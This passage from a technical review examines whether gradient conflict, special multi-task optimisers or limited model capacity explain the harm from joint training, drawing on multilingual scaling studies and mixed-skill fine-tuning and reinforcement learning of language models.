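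Their results also suggest why the special optimisers had seemed to help. On CelebA, where the tasks are 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, they removed dropout and weight penalties. The plain sum and most special optimisers then quickly drove every task's training loss close to its minimum, so optimisation was not the main difficulty. The networks were overfitting, and the special optimisers delayed this. Some of them can stop short of the minimum, as PCGrad does in the two-weight example.

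Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared special optimisers with weighted sums of the task losses instead of the equal sum. They trained small models to translate English into French and one other language. For each pair, they varied French's share of the data from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates. The best of the resulting 54 models formed a curve of trade-offs between the two languages. For French with Chinese or German, the results of every special optimiser fell on that curve.

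The French and Romanian pair was different because Romanian had only 0.6 million training examples, while French had 41 million. A fixed mixture with shares of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results for both languages. The special optimisers ended up with nearly equal weights and did significantly worse on test data.

The two studies agree about special optimisers but not about equal weights. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive even though one task's loss was about ten times the other's. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs came from giving the task with the larger loss a weight below 0.2.

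Poor tuning probably explains many of the earlier gains. In the translation experiments, the choice of a sparse grid of learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. Published error rates on CelebA also differ more between papers than between methods:

| Method | Earlier papers | Xin and colleagues, test data | Xin and colleagues, validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
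| Sum of losses | 8.71–9.99% | 9.23% | 8.73% |
| PCGrad | 8.69–10.01% | 9.35% | 8.89% |
| MGDA | 8.25–10.82% | 9.53% | 9.24% |

Some earlier papers reported results on the same validation data they used to choose the model, which makes errors look lower than they are.

Using a larger network was a better use of computing time than using MGDA. MGDA slowed the 120-million-parameter translation model from 11.5 to 4.8 training steps per second. A 187-million-parameter model trained with an ordinary weighted sum ran at 5.5 steps per second, and its trade-off curve was better for both languages. This is consistent with a shortage of capacity in the smaller model, but a larger model may also translate each language better when trained on that language alone, which the experiment did not test.

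Later benchmarks mostly support the sceptics. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained networks on DomainNet, which contains six kinds of picture, including photographs, paintings and sketches. A small network averaged 46.8% accuracy with equal weights, 48.0% with weights found by an automatic search, and 42.8% with PCGrad. They caution that the special optimisers were not designed for this kind of problem. On CelebA, all the methods they reported for a six-layer network scored within 0.1 points of one another.

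*AutoScale* (2025) examined 19 sets of fixed weights and found that the better ones tended to give the tasks gradients of similar size. This suggests that balance matters, but a fixed weighting can provide it.

There are exceptions. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on three indoor-scene tasks, equal weights improved the average by 0.3% over single-task baselines, PCGrad by 0.2% and IMTL, another special optimiser, by 2.1%. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) reports that its method beat equal weights and most special optimisers on synthetic two-task problems. Neither comparison included a full search over fixed weights, which matched the special optimisers in the translation experiments.

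### Conflict, training and test accuracy

Conflicting gradients could still be harmful even though special optimisers fail, since those optimisers may be bad at removing the effects of conflict. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) therefore examined how joint training changes the course of learning in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* On five collections of image and language tasks, they compared joint and single-task networks at points where both had the same training loss on a task.

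The two networks had different test accuracy at these points, so stopping the network from reaching a low training loss is not the only way joint training does harm. On tasks where joint training had a large effect, good or bad, the gap in test accuracy appeared within a few passes through the data and usually persisted. In a test with pictures of clothing, it was visible when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value.

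They then checked three properties that researchers have linked to test accuracy in single-task training:

- **Sharpness:** how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly.
- **Early Fisher information:** the typical squared size of the gradient early in training, using labels drawn from the network's own predictions.
- **Gradient variance:** how much the gradient differs between examples.

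None of them explained which tasks gained. On the 20 tasks of CIFAR-100, for instance, joint training led to sharper solutions for both "Fruits and Vegetables", which lost 8.8 points of accuracy, and "Fish", which gained 3.5.

In a further experiment, Mueller and colleagues varied the amount of conflict by training three CIFAR-100 tasks with different random sets of partners. They measured the cosine between each target task's gradient and the summed gradient. Lower cosines went with worse values of all three properties, so conflict affected training predictably. But the cosine correlated very little with test accuracy. For the "Fish" task, the partners that conflicted most gave the highest accuracy.

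Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They applied a single joint update to a partly trained DomainNet network, varying the weight given to the partner task, and measured the change in validation performance. Conflict and harm were not strongly correlated, and some of the worst harm occurred when the gradients agreed closely. A single update cannot show the long-term effect of conflict. But they also compare conflicting tasks to a penalty on large weights, which often pulls against the task's gradient and raises the training loss, yet can improve test accuracy by reducing overfitting. A conflicting task may reduce overfitting in the same way, which would help explain the result.

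They proposed that harm arises when the partner's data make the training distribution less like the target's test data. When the target was "Painting", increasing the partner's weight first raised the network's confidence on test images and then lowered it. The effect on accuracy likewise went from positive to negative. For "Quickdraw", a set of simple line drawings, confidence fell steadily and joint training hurt accuracy at every weight. This evidence is only suggestive, because confidence is an indirect measure of how well two distributions match.

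The result for "Painting" also shows that whether a partner helps or hurts can depend on the weights. With equal weights, 23 of the 30 target-partner pairs in DomainNet lowered the target's accuracy.

The ForkMerge method uses this finding. It repeatedly makes two copies of the network, trains one on the target alone and the other jointly, and averages their weights in the proportion that works best on validation data. This removed the harm in all 30 pairings. With all six domains, average accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 69.8% for single-task training, 63.0% for equal task weights and 63.3% for PCGrad.

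However, ForkMerge produces a separate final network for each target, so no network has to handle all six domains at once. Training one network on everything and then fine-tuning a copy for each domain reached 70.4%. The experiment therefore does not rule out limited capacity as a cause of the losses under equal weights.

### What weighted sums miss in small models

Weighted sums also have a limitation when capacity is scarce. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) showed that, in linear networks whose shared layer has fewer columns than there are tasks, adjusting the weights cannot in general reach every best trade-off, meaning every solution in which no task can improve without another getting worse.

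Suppose three tasks share one column, the inputs vary equally in all directions, and the tasks' ideal coefficient vectors have equal lengths and pairwise cosines of −0.3. The table shows the share of each task's output variance that different columns explain.

| Shared column | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for equal weights | 87% | 22% | 22% | 43% |
| Equally good for equal weights | 65% | 65% | 0% | 43% |
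| Balanced | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The balanced column is one of the best trade-offs, but no weighted sum selects it. If the weights add up to 1, at least one task has a weight of 1/3 or more. A column devoted to that task explains all of it and 9% of each of the others, for a weighted average of at least 39%. The balanced column scores 35% whatever the weights are.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted three torques from robotics data with a one-column network. They tried 100,000 random sets of weights, and the resulting solutions concentrated on one or two tasks. MGDA and a variant of it found more balanced solutions.

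This is an advantage for special optimisers, but they only change how the shortage is divided among the tasks. In the table's balanced column, 65% of every task is still unexplained, and only a wider layer could reduce that.

The problem disappears when the shared layer is wide enough to match every single-task network, as in the earlier proof for linear and ReLU networks. Each task can then reach the same lowest training loss under any positive task weights, though the weights can still affect test accuracy, as the Romanian experiment shows.

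It is unclear how many real networks are that large. Language models keep improving with size, which suggests that even large ones have not reached that size. But Xin and colleagues used small translation models to increase competition, and weighted sums still matched every special optimiser. The theory covers only linear networks with a single column or one column fewer than there are tasks, so it does not show how often the problem arises in practice.

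### Conflict and model size

If larger networks do better at joint training because their tasks conflict less, conflict should fall as networks grow. Royer and colleagues tested this by varying width and depth and comparing each joint network with single-task networks of the same size. Joint training tended to do better relative to single-task training in larger networks, and for photographs and sketches it went from hurting performance to improving it.

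The share of conflicting gradients hardly changed with network size. On a set of seven tasks such as estimating depth in indoor scenes, changing the learning rate produced 27 times as much variance in that share as changing the width. Fewer conflicts therefore do not seem to explain why the larger networks did better, although this measure ignores how strong the conflicts are. When *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) varied model size while keeping the strength of conflict and the optimiser's noise constant, the chance that an update conflicted with no task rose only gradually with size.

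Conflict appears to be rare in some large language models. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured it while training a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. The cosine between gradients seldom fell below −0.1 for different languages and was mostly positive for different kinds of English text. PCGrad performed much like ordinary training, since it had little to correct. They say conflict is common in small language models, but these measurements do not include any. The difference could also come from the tasks, which all involve predicting the next word.

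### What a measured cosine can predict

A small step of size $\eta$ on task 2 changes task 1's loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_1\cdot g_2.$$

A negative cosine between two tasks' gradients predicts that the next small step on one task will raise the other's training loss. It does not predict the effect of thousands of steps or the error on new data.

Joint training can also hurt a task when the cosine is near zero. Kang found that the gradients of the alloy tasks were nearly at right angles, with a slight conflict between resistivity and hardness, but joint training still hurt hardness predictions. Kang attributes the harm to the gradients, but the amount of resistivity data had a large effect. The share of hardness variance explained was 0.83 with 1,000 resistivity measurements, 0.87 with 5,000 and 0.67 with 52,388. This resembles the linear regression results, in which data from another task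 help up to a point and then hurt. The slight gradient conflict, repeated over many steps, could also have contributed.

Researchers also use "interference" for gradients that do not conflict, as Huang and colleagues did for their smallest OLMo model. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) measures interference by the inner product of two tasks' gradients, even though, under its theory, the cosine between those gradients is positive in supervised fine-tuning of language models.

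Conflict rates may still be of some use in judging which tasks fit together. In Royer and colleagues' experiments, "Quickdraw" had unusually frequent conflicts and unusually poor results in joint training, whatever the size of the network. But the rates also depend on the learning rate and batch size, and they often rose late in training while the loss was still falling. Frequent conflict is most informative when a task's training loss also stays well above that of a single-task network, since this points to a problem with optimisation or capacity. Widening the shared layer or changing the task weights can help show which it is. If the training losses are equally low and only the test accuracy is worse, removing conflict is unlikely to help.

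## Evidence from models trained on many languages

To test whether limited capacity causes harm, researchers need many tasks of the same kind and models of many sizes. Multilingual language modeling provides both. Predicting text in each language is a separate task with the same form, so researchers can add languages without changing the loss or the architecture. They can also vary how similar the languages are and how much text they use from each. In this section, capacity means parameter count unless width is specified.

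### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained networks to fill in missing words in text from 7 to 100 languages. They tested the networks on XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved the results, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Adding more languages without enlarging the network then lowered accuracy on all of them, and overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages but 67.7% with 100. The researchers called this the "curse of multilinguality" and attributed it to each language having a smaller share of the network's capacity.

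To test that explanation, they made the networks wider as they added languages, from 768 units for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language network matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language network was still less accurate. They attributed this to its vocabulary, the fixed list of 150,000 words and word pieces that the network can read. In another 100-language test, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries raised accuracy by 2.8%, even though they narrowed the rest of the network to keep the parameter count constant. Accuracy therefore depends on how the parameters are divided between the vocabulary and the rest of the network, as well as on how many there are.

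A later comparison of existing models also suggests that the vocabulary contributes to multilingual models' weaker performance. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) reports that multilingual models were worse than monolingual ones at telling apart the senses of ambiguous words in English and Spanish. The multilingual models also split more words into several pieces. Together, this splitting and two measures of the models' internal workings statistically accounted for the gap, but this correlation cannot show which factor caused it.

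The widening experiment has two weaknesses as a test of capacity. Each added language reduced the others' share of the training batches, so the networks trained less on each language as well as having fewer parameters for it. The experiment also compared a wider 30-language network with a narrow 7-language one. A wider 7-language network might have improved too, which would have left a gap between the two wide networks.

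### A scaling law for adding languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect of adding languages on a much larger scale. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For the question of capacity, they used 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each language in a mixture, and compared them with monolingual and bilingual models. They fitted this formula to the loss on one language:

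$$L = L_0 + a\,K^{\phi} N^{-\alpha} + b\,K^{\psi} D_t^{-\beta}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D_t$ the number of training tokens in the language of interest. The first term is the loss that no model can avoid, the second falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the model is trained on more text. With one language, the formula reduces to a standard scaling law for language models.

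The fitted exponents are $\phi = 0.11$ and $\psi = -0.04$. Because $\phi$ is positive, each added language makes the model behave as if it were smaller. It also makes the model behave as if it had trained on more text in the original language, since $\psi$ is negative. This second effect is positive transfer.

Suppose a developer wants $r$ times as many languages without a higher loss on any of them. The cheapest way is to return each of the last two terms to its old value, which requires

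$$\frac{N'}{N} = r^{\phi/\alpha}, \qquad \frac{D_t'}{D_t} = r^{\psi/\beta}.$$

Total data then grows by a factor of $r^{1+\psi/\beta}$. Longpre and colleagues calculate this for four times as many languages, and the other rows are calculated from the same exponents.

| Languages | Parameters | Total data | Data per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.18× | 1.66× | 0.83× | 1.96× |
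| 4× | 1.40× | 2.74× | 0.68× | 3.84× |
| 10× | 1.75× | 5.3× | 0.53× | 9.3× |
| 50× | 2.6× | 17× | 0.34× | 44× |

One model for 50 languages needs about 2.6 times the parameters of a monolingual model, while 50 separate models need 50 times as many in total. Joint training saves far less compute, about 12% compared with training the models separately.

The formula also shows why reports of the curse can disagree. The growth factors in the table imply that $\alpha$ is about 0.45 and $\beta$ about 0.15. With those values, quadrupling the number of languages in a model of fixed size has the following effects:

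| Data policy | Model-size term | Data term |
|---|---|---|
| Each language keeps its data | +16% | −5% |
| Total data stays the same | +16% | +16% |

If the total amount of data stays the same as languages are added, performance on every language gets worse. If each language keeps its data, the outcome depends on whether the size term or the data term is larger. A small model with plenty of text gets worse, while a large model with little text can improve. In a model whose size and data are balanced to minimise compute, the data term is about three times the size term, and the two effects almost cancel.

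Longpre and colleagues also plotted the loss of multilingual models relative to a monolingual model of the same size and found that the penalty for multilingual training shrank as models grew. The plot holds total data fixed, so this penalty combines the effects of limited capacity and less text per language.

The formula explains at least 87% of the variance in loss, but a good fit does not prove that capacity is the cause. The mixtures also differed in which languages they contained. Those with four languages contained mostly major languages such as German and Spanish, while the one with 50 included Samoan, Bambara and Yoruba. Some of these have so little text that equal sampling can repeat it many times in a long run, and the formula does not account for repetition. Part of the 0.11 could therefore reflect repeated or lower-quality text.

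### How much one language helps another

Adding a language could affect the others just by taking up part of the training data. He, Benhaim and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, propose that the loss on a language family depends only on that family's share of the data, whatever the other languages are. Longpre and colleagues instead treat text in other languages as a discounted substitute for text in the target language. Leaving out repeated text, their effective amount of data is

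$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_t + \sum_i \tau_i D_i + \tau_{\text{other}} D_{\text{other}},$$

where $\tau_i$ is the value of a token of language $i$, measured in target-language tokens. The sum covers three languages that often appear alongside the target, and all the rest share one value. On mixtures left out of the fitting, this formula explained 82% of the variance in loss, against 70% for the formula of He and colleagues. When all other languages shared a single value, it explained only 66%. So it matters which languages are in the mixture.

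To compare individual pairs, Longpre and colleagues defined a bilingual transfer score. They train a monolingual model on $d_{\text{mono}} = 42$ billion tokens of the target language and record its loss. They then train a model of the same size on equal parts of the target and a source language, and count the tokens $d_{\text{bi}}$ it needs to reach the same loss. The score is

$$\text{BTS} = -\frac{d_{\text{bi}} - 2d_{\text{mono}}}{d_{\text{mono}}} = 2 - \frac{d_{\text{bi}}}{d_{\text{mono}}}.$$

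| Tokens the bilingual model needs | Of these, in the target language | Score | Implied value of a source token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 21 billion | +1 | 1 |
| 63 billion | 31.5 billion | +0.5 | 0.33 |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 100 billion | 50 billion | −0.38 | −0.16 |

At 84 billion tokens, the bilingual model has trained on as much target-language text as the monolingual one, so the source text has neither helped nor hurt. The last column is based on the assumption that the values of source and target text add together. For instance, with a score of +0.5, 31.5 billion source tokens replace 10.5 billion target tokens.

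The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. In these 2-billion-parameter models, the typical source language therefore slowed learning of the target, even when the target kept all its data. A score of −0.23 corresponds to needing about 12% more target-language text than the monolingual model, and −0.39 to about 20% more. Languages from the same family also had higher scores, but script had a larger effect. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a common script helps because the languages can use the same word pieces.

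These averages are consistent with the early gains that Conneau and colleagues found for Swahili and Urdu. The score measures whether source text helps a model that can also get more target text. When little target text exists, even source text of low value may be worth adding. Longpre and colleagues found a related pattern when they continued training a multilingual model on a single language. It started ahead of a model trained on that language from scratch, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

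Transfer between languages was often one-sided, as it can be with the transfer exponent. Across all pairs, the correlation between the scores in the two directions was −0.11. Language pairs that share a family and script, such as French and Spanish, were much more symmetric.

Most of the scores are estimates. The full matrix covers 38 languages and 1,444 ordered pairs, but Longpre and colleagues measured only about 90 pairs directly, all among ten languages with medium or large amounts of text. They estimated the rest from how a multilingual model's loss on each language changed during further training on another. In cross-validation, the estimates explained 85% of the variance in measured scores, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy for languages such as Urdu and Pashto, which appear to conflict with every other language in the matrix. The differences between scripts and between language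 families are also based mainly on estimates.

In other experiments, relatedness between languages had a weaker effect. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested English and Russian as the main companion language for a group of mostly Slavic languages. The two worked equally well until the companion language made up more than half of the data, after which Russian was slightly better. Combining both worked best.

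Fine-tuning a model in one language can improve its results in another by teaching it the task. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) fine-tuned seven language models on Arabic reading-comprehension questions. One model improved by 44 percentage points in Hebrew, a related language, but also by 33 points in French. After accounting for the models' initial accuracy, accuracy rose about 8 points less in related languages than in unrelated ones. The models had probably learned how to answer this kind of question rather than anything about Semitic languages.

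### How much width languages need

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, ask whether a representation of limited width must run out of room as languages are added. They require the representation to meet three conditions. Within each language, the similarities between concepts must rank in the same order as in a good reference space. Each word must be closer to its translations than to any word for another concept. No two words may have almost the same vector.

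They proved that the width needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The construction joins a vector $z_c$ for the concept to a vector $u_\ell$ for the language. If both have length 1, the cosine between concept $c$ in language $\ell$ and concept $d$ in language $m$ is

$$\tfrac12\left[\cos(z_c, z_d) + \cos(u_\ell, u_m)\right].$$

The proof has three main steps:

1. Within one language, the second cosine is always 1, so the order of similarity between concepts does not change.
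2. If the vectors of any two languages are more similar than those of any two concepts, translations are always closest. Suppose different concepts have a cosine of at most 0.6 and different languages have a cosine of 0.8. Then "dog" and German "Hund" have a cosine of 0.9, while "dog" and "cat" have at most 0.8.
3. The number of language vectors that can be this similar and still stay distinguishable grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The extra width therefore grows logarithmically with the number of languages.

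No representation can do fundamentally better, because even the translations of a single word must stay a minimum angle apart. However, Bafna and colleagues show that only 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

The result makes it unlikely that width alone explains the curse, but it does not cover parameter count, which is what Conneau and colleagues meant by capacity. A network also needs parameters to turn sentences into these vectors, because it must know each language's words and grammar. The theorem does not count those parameters. Similarly, a network needs less to store features in superposition than to compute with them. The theorem also assumes that all languages express the same concepts with the same relations between them.

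Bafna and colleagues trained small four-layer networks on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. Representation quality declined consistently in four of them. It did not decline consistently in the other four, which generally kept plenty of text for the languages being tested. For example, when ten major languages kept all their data, adding other languages had little effect on them. This suggests that much of the decline came from seeing less text in the tested languages, even in very small networks. But these networks saw at most 500 million tokens of any language, so they may have been short of data rather than parameters. The formula in *ATLAS* predicts little harm in that case.

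### Less text or worse text

Foroutan and colleagues looked for the curse of multilinguality in larger models, with 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them in English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. They divided the remaining tokens among those languages in two ways. The natural distribution matches each language's share of text on the web. Temperature sampling gives more weight to languages with less text, so that a language with 1,000 times as much text as another appears only about eight times as often.

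| Number of languages | English loss, natural distribution | English loss, temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

The loss on other languages also stayed stable under the natural distribution, but rose by up to about 0.1 under temperature sampling. Much of that rise came from giving the larger languages less text. When Foroutan and colleagues roughly doubled the number of languages but kept the amount of data for the existing ones fixed, the loss rose less. They attribute the remaining harm under temperature sampling to noisy text from very small languages, and call it a "curse of data quality".

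This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the quality of the text while keeping the amount and the languages the same. Temperature sampling also repeats small languages more often and reduces the share of German and French, two languages that may help English. The stable results under the natural distribution are not strong evidence against a capacity limit, because the added languages have little text, so they take up little of the training and may need little of the model's capacity.

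Another experiment by Foroutan and colleagues is a better test, because the added task was large. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 90 billion tokens in 29 languages other than English, and added up to 135 billion tokens of English. The loss on the other languages hardly changed, and models with 3 billion parameters behaved similarly. Either the models had enough capacity for the added English, or English helped the other languages about as much as it hurt them. Foroutan and colleagues still list finite capacity as one cause of the curse of multilinguality, partly because introducing languages in stages did not improve the final results, but the failure of one training method is weak evidence for that.

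Adding languages greatly hurts some small models but seems to do little harm to others. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) reports little evidence that learning a second language harmed small models' performance in the first. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested models that convert informal spelling into standard spelling. With 12 languages, performance fell by about 40% when each added language brought more training data, and by about 52% when the total was fixed. The paper concludes that data volume does not explain the decline, but the larger drop with a fixed total suggests that having less text per language made it worse. The paper acknowledges that its design cannot separate the effects of having too few parameters from those of reduced exposure and interference.

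### Holding each language's data fixed

Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, removed two of these complications. Their models read text as images, so they have no vocabulary that the languages must share. They used the same amount of text for each language, however many languages a model was trained on. They also doubled the batch size for 8 languages and quadrupled it for 16, so that every model went through each language's text about 4.3 times.

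One study trained models on English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese, then added other languages and measured how well the models handled the original four. Going from 4 to 16 languages lowered average performance on all five benchmarks. A larger model trained on the same 16 languages did better on every benchmark than the small model trained on four. The table gives F1 scores for one benchmark, in which models sort sentences by topic.

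| Language | 4 languages, 86 million parameters | 16 languages, 86 million parameters | 16 languages, 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 |
| Hindi | 84.0 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| Ukrainian | 83.8 | 80.8 | 86.8 |
| Chinese | 82.9 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| Average | 84.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 |

The average score recovered completely, although Hindi and Chinese stayed slightly below their original scores. On most benchmarks with 8 languages, adding four in the Latin script hurt the original languages about as much as adding four in new scripts. Using a familiar script therefore did not reduce the harm from adding languages, at least for models that read images.

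Neither reduced exposure nor a crowded vocabulary can explain the loss in this experiment. Limited capacity is the most natural remaining explanation, but Kesen and colleagues trained each model only once and raised the learning rate along with the batch size, so chance and optimisation may have contributed. They also did not train the larger model on only four languages, where it might have scored well above 84.7. If so, the extra parameters would have compensated for the harm from the added languages without removing it.

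The bilingual experiments in *ATLAS* come closer to isolating capacity because they compare each bilingual model with a monolingual model of the same size. A score of zero means that both models needed the same amount of target-language text. Longpre and colleagues trained bilingual models in about 15 language pairs at roughly ten sizes. For pairs that interfered with each other in small models, such as English and Chinese, the scores moved towards zero as the models grew. Neither a lack of target-language text nor the general advantage of larger models can explain this. However, larger networks can also be easier to train, so the result shows that size reduces interference, but not that the small models lacked the capacity for both languages.

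## Evidence from language models trained on many skills and kinds of data

As with languages, researchers can test whether joint training on skills such as mathematics and programming, or on kinds of data such as text and speech, does less harm in larger models. Harm that persists as models grow is less likely to come from limited capacity than from the data, the training procedure or conflicts between what the tasks require. Capacity here means parameter count, except in the parts on factual memory, where it is measured in bits.

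### Fine-tuning on mixtures of skills

T5 put every language task into a text-to-text format, so that one model could train on many of them. In FLAN and ExT5 (both 2022), adding more tasks often improved results, although ExT5 also showed that some tasks hurt one another.

Haque, Afrin and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks*, compared joint and single-task training at four model sizes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models to write code, summarise it in English, and translate it between Java and C#. They used QLoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives scores for how similar the models' outputs were to reference answers, first for single-task and then for joint training.

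| Parameters | Python summaries | Java to C# | C# to Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.3 → 19.4 | 75.8 → 68.9 | 75.4 → 68.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.1 → 22.9 | 72.3 → 73.1 | 69.4 → 70.7 |
| 3 billion | 23.3 → 29.9 | 66.8 → 62.9 | 72.8 → 71.2 |
| 7 billion | 16.5 → 30.8 | 77.7 → 55.4 | 71.3 → 49.8 |

Joint training improved Python summaries at every size. It hurt translation at three of the four sizes, and by far the most in the largest model. If a shortage of capacity were the cause, the largest model should have been hurt least. For writing code, the differences at the three smaller sizes were not statistically significant.

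The results at 7 billion parameters may be unreliable, since Haque and colleagues trained only one model per setting and the single-task scores rise and fall as model size increases. The joint model's C# translations also contained 16% fewer tokens than the single-task model's, so it may have left out parts of programs. When they repeated the comparison with CodeLlama, another 7-billion-parameter model, joint training lowered the two translation scores by only 2.8 and 2.5 points.

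*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* reports smaller effects for reasoning skills. It compares models fine-tuned on example answers in one area (mathematics, science, logic or code) with a model fine-tuned on all four. Joint training lowered average accuracy over six benchmarks by 0.3 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.9 points in a 7-billion-parameter model. This fits the explanation that tasks compete for a network's limited capacity, but both changes are smaller than the typical uncertainty on a single benchmark, which is one to three points.

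The conflicts named in the paper's title arise mainly when the model learns the four skills one after another. With this sequential training, average accuracy was 13.8 points below the single-task models for the smaller model and 15.4 points below for the larger. The same networks learned all four skills almost without loss when the examples were mixed, so the problem was forgetting rather than a lack of capacity. Fine-tuning on a single skill can cause similar losses. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics raised its score on school arithmetic problems from 9.8% to 45.0% but lowered its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews from 31.8% to 21.6%.

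Some harmful combinations stay harmful over a wide range of sizes. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) generated eight types of question from 110 neuroscience papers. The types included definitions, critiques of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. In each of 751 runs, they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples divided equally among some of the types and tested it on a type left out of training.

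Replacing an average type of training example with critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.3 to 11.6 points in models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing it with definitions raised accuracy by 4.4 to 5.8 points. But adding multi-hop questions to the mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points in the largest model. Training that model on all seven other types raised its multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%. Dropping critiques and two other types, while keeping the total number of examples the same, raised it to 34%.

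These results do not measure negative transfer, because no model trained on the target type alone. But the effect of critiques hardly changed over a 53-fold range of model sizes, so a lack of parameters is an unlikely cause of the interference. Siboni and Rostami do not determine why some types interfere. The form of the answers may be the reason, because an automatic rule scored each answer by its similarity to a reference answer. When Siboni and Rostami counted only single-sentence answers, the two largest gains from choosing a better mixture remained, but two others vanished or reversed.

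### Reinforcement learning across domains

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes those that pass more likely. The model learns from its own answers instead of imitating someone else's, so training on one domain may interfere less with the others.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) applied this method to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in five domains. The agent domain consists of tasks in which the model calls software tools.

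| Domain (benchmark) | Before | Own domain only | All five domains | Effect of joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 | +3.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 | −1.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | −0.2 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | +1.7 |
| Agent tasks (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | +1.6 |

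Joint training did better in three of the five domains, even though each received less training than in its own run. The joint run took 1,000 steps for all five domains, while each single-domain run took 400. This difference may explain why joint training did worse in coding. When the single-domain runs were cut to 200 steps each, to match the joint run's total, joint training did better by an average of 4.15 points over nine benchmarks.

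Training on mathematics alone raised the science score to 58.5, more than training on science did. The paper suggests that the science benchmarks depend more on reasoning and calculation than on scientific knowledge. None of the other four domains improved agent scores by more than 0.6 points when used alone for training, probably because their answers involve no tool calls. They seem to have helped only when the model was also trained on tool use.

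Other studies find that transfer depends on the pair of domains and the starting model:

- In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on logic puzzles often improved mathematics but lowered coding scores. Training on code improved reasoning in other domains for a model that had already learned to follow instructions, but could hold it back in one that had not.
- *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) ranks mathematics among the domains that help others least, out of six. A training schedule that took transfer into account raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points over three other schedules, in models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters.
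- *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared mathematics with open-ended conversation. Training on chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training with an automatic checker improved open-ended answers much less.

There is little sign that using larger models removes the harm from joint training. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, joint reinforcement learning scored on average 0.3 points below single-domain training at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.9 points below it at 7 billion. On code, the gap grew from 0.9 to 2.4 points. These differences are again close to the noise. The one-sided transfer in *Where and What to Reward?* also held across model sizes, which suggests that it depends on what the training rewards rather than on capacity. But the models in these studies had at most 8 billion parameters,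 and most experiments used only one or two sizes.

With reinforcement learning, training on the domains in sequence did not cause the collapse seen in fine-tuning on example answers. Average accuracy was about one point higher than with single-domain training at both sizes. Reinforcement learning left more of the earlier learning intact because it changed the weights far less, by an average distance of about 0.03 compared with 7.4 for fine-tuning.

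### Text with images and speech

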